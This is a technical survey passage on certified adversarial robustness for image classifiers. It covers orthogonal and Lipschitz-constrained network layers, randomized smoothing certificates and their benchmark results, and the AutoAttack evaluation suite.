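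On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network had slightly higher clean accuracy than an ordinary network (96.28% against 95.63%) and higher accuracy under small FGSM perturbations (81.76% against 76.62%). Cisse and colleagues tried no attack stronger than FGSM. Tsuzuku and colleagues later ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5, the Parseval network was 17.92% accurate, compared with 20.98% for an ordinary network.

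They give two explanations. The first is that many networks use batch normalisation, which divides each feature by its typical spread and can cancel a limit on the weights. Dividing by 0.1, for example, stretches distances tenfold. The second is that the penalty does nothing to enlarge the margin. Lipschitz-margin training addresses both problems and kept 55.11% accuracy in the same test, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 96.38% against 98.30% for the Parseval network.

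### Layers that cannot stretch distances

A designer can parameterise each layer so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, instead of penalising weights that make the constant large. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. The other singular values can still be much smaller than 1, so a deep network can lose most of its signal.

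*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) describes how layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can shrink the differences between inputs that the network needs to classify them. If each of 20 layers shrinks these differences by a tenth, only 12% of their size reaches the output. The certificate still divides the margin by L = 1, even though the network's actual slope, and so the margin, is about eight times smaller. Orthogonal layers avoid this loss because all their singular values equal 1.

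Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so most methods let it adjust a free matrix B and convert B into an orthogonal one. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use a map from the nineteenth century:

A = B − Bᵀ, and Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If a matrix B has the rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, −0.4), subtracting its transpose gives A, with the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The Cayley transform then maps A to Q, with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Q sends the vector (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1.

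Q is orthogonal for every B. Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of I − A is I + A, so the factors cancel when Q is multiplied by its transpose, leaving the identity. The inverse of I + A always exists because Ax is orthogonal to x for every vector x, so x + Ax is zero only when x is zero. The map produces every orthogonal matrix except those that send some non-zero vector to its negative.

Image networks also need convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. Written as a single matrix, a convolution with 64 features per position on a 32 by 32 image has 65,536 rows and columns, too many to invert at every training step. A Fourier transform splits it into 1,024 matrices of 64 by 64, one per frequency. Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley map to each matrix and transform the results back. The filter has to wrap around from one edge of the image to the other, and the layer is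 much slower than a plain convolution.

Other methods make different compromises:

| Layer | How it prevents stretching |
|---|---|
| BCOP, 2019 | Chains small orthogonal filters, each of which takes some features from one position and the rest from its neighbour |
| SOC, 2021 | Uses the series exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, which is orthogonal whenever Aᵀ = −A |
| AOL, 2022 | Shrinks each column of the weight matrix by an amount that depends on its overlap with the other columns |
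| SLL, 2023 | Subtracts a scaled correction from the input, with the activation function inside the layer |
| BRO, 2025 | Reflects the input, using I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ for a free matrix V |

BCOP, the method of Li and colleagues, is limited because orthogonal convolutions form many separate sets, at least 8,450 for 2 by 2 filters with 64 features, and gradient descent cannot move from one set to another. Doubling the number of features lets a single set represent all the convolutions that BCOP can build at the original size, but it quadruples the number of parameters. Singla and Feizi, in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), add that BCOP covers only some orthogonal convolutions and gives no guarantee about its approximation error. Their own SOC layer recomputes its series for every input, which also slows prediction. AOL and SLL need no inverses or long series. Their layers are not exactly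 orthogonal, though training tends to bring them close. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these layers in one software library.

### Activations that preserve distances

An orthogonal layer loses its advantage if a ReLU follows it, because a ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0 and so erases the difference between them. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved that a ReLU network is linear if its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and its single output has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. Such a network cannot compute even the absolute value |x|. In the paper's experiments, ReLU networks with constrained weight norms kept most activations positive, where a ReLU changes nothing, and so lost much of their ability to compute non-linear functions.

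Their replacement sorts values instead of deleting them. The simplest version, now usually called MinMax, splits the features into pairs and puts the larger value of each pair first, so (−1, 2) becomes (2, −1). Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the size of small changes.

The absolute value function illustrates the difference between MinMax and ReLU. A first layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MinMax sorts this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a second layer with the same two weights returns |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. With ReLU in place of MinMax, the largest multiple of |x| that a second layer of norm 1 can return is |x|/2, so the certificate would be half as large for the same decision.

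Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-constrained networks with sorting can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that this result uses the ℓ∞ geometry and does not carry over directly to ℓ2 certificates. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), Murari and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can also approximate all such functions if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. SLL has this structure. Nobody has proved the same for functions with several outputs, such as a list of class scores.

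### Losses that enlarge the margin

With L fixed at 1, the radius depends only on the margin. A network that barely prefers the right class has a valid but useless certificate, so training has to ask for more than a correct answer. A hinge loss does this directly:

loss = Σ max(0, κ − (z_y − z_j)), where j runs over all classes except y.

To certify a radius of ε, the designer sets κ = √2·Lε. For ε = 72/255 and L = 1, κ is about 0.4. A wrong class that scores 0.3 below the correct one then adds 0.1 to the loss, and one that scores 0.5 below adds nothing. Tsuzuku and colleagues get a smoother version by adding √2·Lε to every wrong class's score before computing the usual cross-entropy, which trains the network to score the correct class highest even after the addition.

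A 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin, because the certified radii of two images with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Later losses therefore differ mainly in where they encourage large margins. EMMA, from 2023, requires the full margin only over the closest competing class. The loss for BRONet, a 2025 network made of BRO layers, gives less weight to images that already have large margins, so training focuses more on the rest.

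### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

The maps from B to Q all take time, because training has to evaluate them and differentiate through them at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, dispensed with B. Their network starts with orthogonal weights, and the optimiser takes only steps that keep them orthogonal:

X ← X·exp(Δ), with Δᵀ = −Δ.

The optimiser computes Δ from the gradient after removing the part that would break orthogonality. Since exp(Δ) is a rotation and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, the new X stays orthogonal. SOC uses the same exponential for the entire weight matrix, but here it represents only one training step. That step is tiny in a large network, so a few terms of the series are enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, I + Δ + Δ²/2 changes lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors add up, so after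 each pass through the data Hu and colleagues replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

No one knows how to take such steps on convolutional filters directly. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter for a single feature can preserve all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore has no learned filters. Each block multiplies the features at every position by an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and mixes the features again. This resembles BCOP's building block, which also takes some features from a neighbouring position. Certified accuracy was 53.6% without any shifts and 67.4% with every feature shifted.

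The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. It scored half a point higher than MinMax.

### Certified accuracy since 2021

The table gives Hu and colleagues' reported results on CIFAR-10. LiResNet (2023) estimates each block's Lipschitz constant during training and penalises the product of these constants. Only the result in the last row used synthetic training images, which were made by a diffusion model.

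| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC, 2021 | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL, 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
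| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, synthetic data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by almost 12 points from the Cayley network to the large LipNeXt, and a still larger model trained with synthetic data gained more than 20 points over Cayley. At 108/255, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy of the networks trained without synthetic data, but it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. The large LipNeXt does slightly worse than the small one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

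Much of the progress comes from data rather than better layers. When Lai and colleagues, who designed BRONet, trained seven kinds of Lipschitz network with synthetic images, all seven reached a certified accuracy between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. The Cayley version reached 77.7%, more than the large LipNeXt trained without such images, with about a quarter of the parameters. It was also three times as large as the Cayley network of 2021, so data does not explain all of its improvement. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain requires adding twice as many images as the last.

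Critics had long pointed to the poor results of Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, LiResNet certified 14.2% of the images, with 18.8% clean accuracy, and a LipNeXt with two billion parameters certified 22.4%, with 41.0% clean accuracy. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by less than one grey level. At a radius of 36/255, a separately trained LipNeXt of the same size certified 41.2%, with 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet had already certified 40.7% at that radius with 86 million parameters and synthetic images, so LipNeXt gained half a point with a model 23 times as large but without the extra data.

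Even with one billion parameters, LipNeXt trained faster than BRONet. On one machine with eight H100 graphics processors, each pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt and 10.5 for BRONet. LipNeXt avoids Fourier transforms and runs in 16-bit arithmetic, which occasionally caused numerical overflow in LiResNet.

### Width and depth

Hu and colleagues tested different shapes of LipNeXt on 400 of the ImageNet classes, which is an easier task than using all of them. The network's width is the number of features at each position.

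| Layers | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of the width added between three and four points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off, but quadrupled the number of parameters. Depth helped up to 32 layers and much less after that. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 layers did best (30.0%), ahead of 8 wider layers (28.6%) and 128 narrower ones (28.9%). The 128-layer network has the same depth and width as the one in the bottom row of the table, which scored 26.8%. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Gaps of a point or two between these settings may therefore mean little, and it is unclear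 whether depth stops helping at 64 layers. The gain from width is too large to be explained by this discrepancy.

### What the constraint costs

Even the best of these networks are less accurate on clean images than standard ones. The gap is small on CIFAR-10 with synthetic data, where LipNeXt reaches 92.7% and standard networks reach about 96%. It is very large on ImageNet, where the best standard model in Bunzel's comparison scores about 91%.

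Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not in itself force this loss of accuracy. For two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function, so a 1-Lipschitz function can represent any decision boundary. Brau and colleagues use the term "signed distance classifiers" for networks designed to output this distance. The certificate such a network gives equals the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Training for wide margins explains part of the loss. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 16 points lower when it is trained for a radius of 1 than when it is trained for 36/255. The rest may come from the difficulty of training, since many Lipschitz networks underfit even CIFAR-100.

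The constraint also rules out standard pretrained classifiers. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to keep those classifiers by using the margin bound to detect attacks. A perturbation of small size ε can push an image only slightly past the decision boundary, so a successful adversarial example must have a small margin. A detector therefore catches all such attacks if it rejects every input whose margin is below a threshold proportional to Lε, where L is the classifier's Lipschitz constant.

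For an ordinary network, the valid bound on the Lipschitz constant L is too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value, which gives a guarantee only for some inputs. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack within the budget, 62% to 82% of them with a formal certificate. But the detectors also rejected many clean images. At ε = 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of them, and 32.2% even after the classifier was adversarially trained.

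As with the verification tools, a programming error can make a certificate wrong. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and colleagues of the published code for GloRo, a Lipschitz network from 2021. Flaws in the code allowed a model to receive certificates for 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. LipNeXt's 16-bit arithmetic raises a related concern because its weights are orthogonal only up to rounding.

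The most serious obstacle to wider use is attention, the operation at the centre of transformers. Attention takes an image as a list of vectors called tokens, compares the tokens by multiplying them together, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens. Because the tokens determine both the weights and the values being averaged, the slope of the output with respect to the input has no upper limit.

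Suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, and the layer's parameters all equal 1. The output for the first token is the average of the three, 0. Moving that token slightly above 0 shifts weight from the token at −10 to the token at 10, and the output moves about 67 times as far as the token did. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100 instead, the output moves about 6,667 times as far. Restricting the tokens to a fixed range gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but in this example it grows with the square of the range.

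Researchers have replaced the dot product in attention with a squared distance or a bounded similarity, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. The squared-distance bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. The modified versions of attention have so far been more useful for stabilizing training than for certification. LipNeXt borrows parts of the transformer's design but leaves out attention. Randomized smoothing, which imposes a Lipschitz constraint by averaging a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input, works with any classifier, including a transformer.

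## Randomized smoothing, 2018–2026

A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and returns the class that gets the most votes:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

Here f is the ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, whereas the certificates described below cover changes of length 0.5 to 3.

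### Origin in differential privacy

The first guarantee of this kind came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy limits how much a randomized computation on a database can reveal about any single record. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. For any two images x and x′ within the permitted distance, and any set S of outputs, the randomized classifier A has to satisfy

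P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^τ · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + s, where τ and s are small constants.

If s is zero, an attacker can divide the correct class's average score by at most e^τ and multiply a rival's by at most e^τ. The answer is therefore safe if the correct class's average score is more than e^(2τ) times every rival's. With τ = 0.5 this factor is about 2.7, so a score of 0.7 against 0.2 is enough. An attack twice as large doubles τ and raises the factor to 7.4.

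PixelDP can add noise to the image or after an early layer. For ImageNet, it used a small noisy autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, in front of a pretrained Inception network. This combined network was certified on 60% of the test images against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1, with a loss of 8.5 points of clean accuracy. Nobody had certified a network of that size before, but the radius was small.

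### The tight radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class, and pB the same probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

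where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The privacy argument, even with τ and s chosen as favourably as possible, gives only about 0.2 for the same votes.

The proof works by finding the worst base classifier consistent with the votes. With two classes, when an attacker shifts the image, class A loses the most votes if its region consists of the points that are common in the noise cloud around the original image and rare in the cloud around the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio of the densities depends only on a point's position along the direction of the shift, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

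In the example, this boundary lies 0.64 from the image, the distance at which 90% of the noisy copies fall on the image's side. Moving the image 0.4 toward it cuts class A's share to about 68%, and moving the image 0.64 cuts the share to half. No other base classifier with the same votes at the original image loses them faster. The real classifier might have this flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about that classifier.

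Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof that shows how smoothing acts as a Lipschitz constraint. Averaging over the noise smooths out abrupt changes in the base classifier's label. They proved that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every class and every base classifier. A change of length r therefore lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each, so the smoothed classifier's label cannot change while 2r/σ is less than the gap between them. This gives the formula above. The gap corresponds to the margin in a Lipschitz network, but the constraint comes from the averaging rather than from the layers.

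### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Label 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA, chosen so that it exceeds the true value with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
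4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The second step needs fresh copies because the votes that selected the candidate would tend to overstate its support. The last step can use the simpler formula because pB cannot exceed 1 − pA. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the bound is about 0.897, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63 instead of the 0.64 that pA = 0.9 would give.

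Certifying the largest radii takes many more samples. If all n votes go to the same class, the lower bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, which no attack can change. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million.

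Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while a prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. When making such a prediction, the smoothed classifier abstains unless a statistical test at level α rules out a tie between the top two classes. With 100 copies, a vote of 70 to 30 passes the test but 60 to 40 does not. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a wrong answer but not an abstention, so an attacker can exploit this rule with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave the vote too close to pass the test.

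### Better base classifiers

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are worthless if it cannot recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, with an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier. Their attack looks for an x′ within the budget that maximises

−log( average of F_y(x′ + noise) ),

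where F_y is the base network's probability for the correct class and the average runs over a few draws of the noise. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses instead, and that attack worked badly. The order matters. If two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, their losses are 0.1 and 6.9. An attack on the average loss concentrates on the second copy, which already votes for the wrong class. An attack on the average probability gains more by working on the first.

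Training then uses noisy copies of the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Adversarially training the base classifier without noise in the attack did noticeably worse. The training is a heuristic, but the certificates remain valid because the sampling procedure does not depend on how the network was trained.

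*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of a pretrained classifier without retraining it, and treats the pair as the base classifier. This also works for an online image-recognition service whose model the user cannot see. The certificates were weaker than those of Cohen and colleagues, especially for such black-box services.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. Such a model expects an image shrunk by a factor √a, with noise of variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step of the diffusion process. Shrinking the smoothed classifier's noisy image by √a gives noise of variance aσ², so the two match when

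σ² = (1 − a)/a.

If σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, a is 0.8. The defence uses the step with that value, denoises the image once and classifies the result.

Generating an image with a diffusion model takes hundreds of denoising steps, but in denoised smoothing one step worked better than many. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each extra step adds fresh noise and makes the denoiser fill in details that weren't in the original image, which amounts to guessing the class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that errors accumulate over the steps and move the result away from the clean image.

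The table lists ImageNet results collected by Carlini and colleagues. The figure for each radius comes from the noise level that did best at that radius, and the clean accuracy is that of the classifier used for radius 0.5.

| Base classifier | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 33.0% | 16.0% | – | – |
| Trained on noise, 2019 | 67.0% | 49.0% | 29.0% | 12.0% |
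| Adversarially trained, 2019 | 65.0% | 56.0% | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| Custom denoiser, 2020 | 60.0% | 33.0% | 6.0% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

At radius 1.0, the diffusion denoiser reached 54.3% certified accuracy, compared with 37% for training on noise and 14% for the custom denoiser. Its advantage shrinks as the radius grows, and at 3.0 the best specially trained classifier reached 23.4%. Part of the gain at small radii comes from outside data and larger models. The ImageNet system has 857 million parameters, and the CIFAR-10 classifier had been trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, adversarially trained smoothing with extra data had already reached 63.4%, compared with 63.0% for the diffusion method. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised the diffusion method's figure to 65.5%.

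### The average certified radius

Because the ranking changes with the radius, many papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. Chenhao Sun and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop using this metric, and a simple example supports them. A classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image is right on a tenth of them, and its votes are always unanimous. With 100,000 samples and σ = 10, its average certified radius is 3.8, the most a perfect classifier could score with σ = 1.

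Average certified radius also gives more weight to improvements on images that are already easy. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 0.52σ, even though the second change gives an undecided image a certificate. A training method can therefore improve the average while doing worse on hard images. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii makes this visible.

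### A noise level for each image

Using the same σ for every image forces a choice between small and large radii. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun and colleagues let σ vary with the image. An attacker might then change the choice of σ as well as the vote, but the researchers proved that the usual certificate still holds as long as σ stays constant throughout the certified region. They had the proof checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

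Their system smooths two networks. The first chooses the noise level σ by majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and the standard procedure certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The second classifies the image using the chosen σ, and its prediction gets its own certified radius. The final certificate uses the smaller radius, and its failure probability is the sum of the two.

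The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The first two rows use the diffusion denoiser with unmodified models. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, picks the largest σ that still gives a certificate. Multiscale and the dual method both use fine-tuned models.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
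| σ = 1.0 for all images | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The first row contains a zero because of the sampling limit. Even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 3.2σ, which is 1.6 here. The dual method beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, but at every radius one of the fixed noise levels beats it without fine-tuning. The dual method gives users who do not know in advance which radius matters a single classifier that does fairly well at all of them. On CIFAR-10 it took 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

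### Replacing the forward passes

The number of forward passes remains the main practical obstacle. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card. At that speed, certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes two weeks for each noise level.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the noisy passes altogether. They replace all but the last layer of the network with its linear approximation at the image, which makes the class scores approximately Gaussian under noise. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. They draw 100,000 samples from it, which takes little compute, and use the share of samples in which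 the winning class has the highest probability in place of pA in Cohen and colleagues' procedure.

The method cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, it cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues also report 81.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, compared with 41.4% for ordinary smoothing of a network trained on noisy images.

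The Laplace-bridged method is fast, but its certificates so far lack the usual guarantee. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. A theorem in the paper limits this difference only when the scores vary little under noise, and the reported radius does not account for it. The paper's own results suggest that the difference is very large. The method used a network trained without noise. When Lin and colleagues counted real votes for a network trained that way, only 8.4% of the images had a certified majority for the correct class, even at radius zero, compared with 85.4% under the approximation. Direct counting of 100,000 votes is accurate, so most of the fast method's certificates cannot be valid for the smoothed classifier.

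### The barrier for ℓ∞ budgets

Gaussian smoothing certifies predictions against changes of bounded ℓ2 length. An attacker who may change each of d pixel values by ε can produce a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ∞ certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of that size. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so √d is 388 and the usual ε of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. Even if the classifier assigns the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies of the image, the noise's standard deviation σ has to be at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white.

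Lecuyer and colleagues encountered the same factor of √d in 2018 and called for tighter bounds. Cohen and colleagues hoped that a different noise distribution might work for other norms. In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that for the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the noise in almost every pixel has to grow in proportion to √d, whatever its distribution.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, and making an image four times as wide and high multiplies √d by four. Higher resolution alone therefore need not make the problem worse, but it does not make the required radius achievable.

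The barrier matters less on the small images of CIFAR-10, where certifying an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. This roughly matches the 66.04% certified by the best network from certified training, with almost eight points more clean accuracy, though Carlini and colleagues' classifier used a much larger pretrained model. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 24% at radius 1.75, well below the roughly 35% that certified training achieves.

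### Probabilistic and deterministic certificates

For ℓ2 changes to large photographs, smoothing is clearly ahead. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the diffusion denoiser certifies 54.3% of images and has 77.1% clean accuracy, while LipNeXt, the strongest Lipschitz network, certifies 22.4% and has 41.0% clean accuracy. Larger models explain only part of this lead. Cohen and colleagues smoothed the same small network that Wong and colleagues had trained with convex relaxations, and smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the convex relaxation training, which had pushed many of the network's weights to zero.

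The two systems are closer on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt, trained with synthetic images, reaches 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (0.14). The fine-tuned diffusion system reaches 79.3% at the larger radius of 0.25, so the two are probably about level there. The diffusion system is well ahead at larger radii, with 65.5% at 0.5 compared with LipNeXt's 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42).

Hu and colleagues, who designed LipNeXt, object that smoothing can certify an image wrongly, that even a failure rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The last claim is too strong. Reducing the allowed failure rate, α, from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius for 100,000 samples only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of samples restores it. The failures come from chance in the sampling, which the defender controls,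 so an attacker cannot raise α by choosing a particular image, provided that the noise is fresh and unpredictable.

Brau and colleagues say the main obstacles to using randomized smoothing are its heavy computation and its probabilistic guarantee. The computation is the more serious objection, because each certificate takes 10,000 or more forward passes, compared with one for a Lipschitz network. Researchers therefore usually certify no more than 1,000 ImageNet images, which weakens the evidence. Cohen and colleagues' 49% certified accuracy was measured on 500 images and has a standard error of about two points, so small differences between smoothing methods on ImageNet mean little.

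## Standard attacks, continued breaks and automated attackers, 2020–2026

Most published defences have no certificate, so their robustness figures depend on how well someone has attacked them. Until 2020 each team picked and tuned its own attack. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, proposed a common test in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their AutoAttack requires no tuning and runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

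### The four attacks

The first two attacks are improved forms of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running it for longer adds little. Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget, and shortens them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and 80, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

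One version of APGD maximises the cross-entropy loss. This fails on networks with very large scores, because the gradient rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. The other version uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" are the raw class scores):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), where j runs over all classes except y, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores.

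The numerator is the margin. For a cat picture with scores of 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −1.0 for ship, the DLR loss is −1.5/5.1, or about −0.29, and multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. The loss becomes positive when another class scores higher than cat. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, and runs it against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

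The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label instead of the highest loss within the budget. It needs gradients, but it still works on some networks that mask them. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and uses the resulting scores to decide which ones to keep, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

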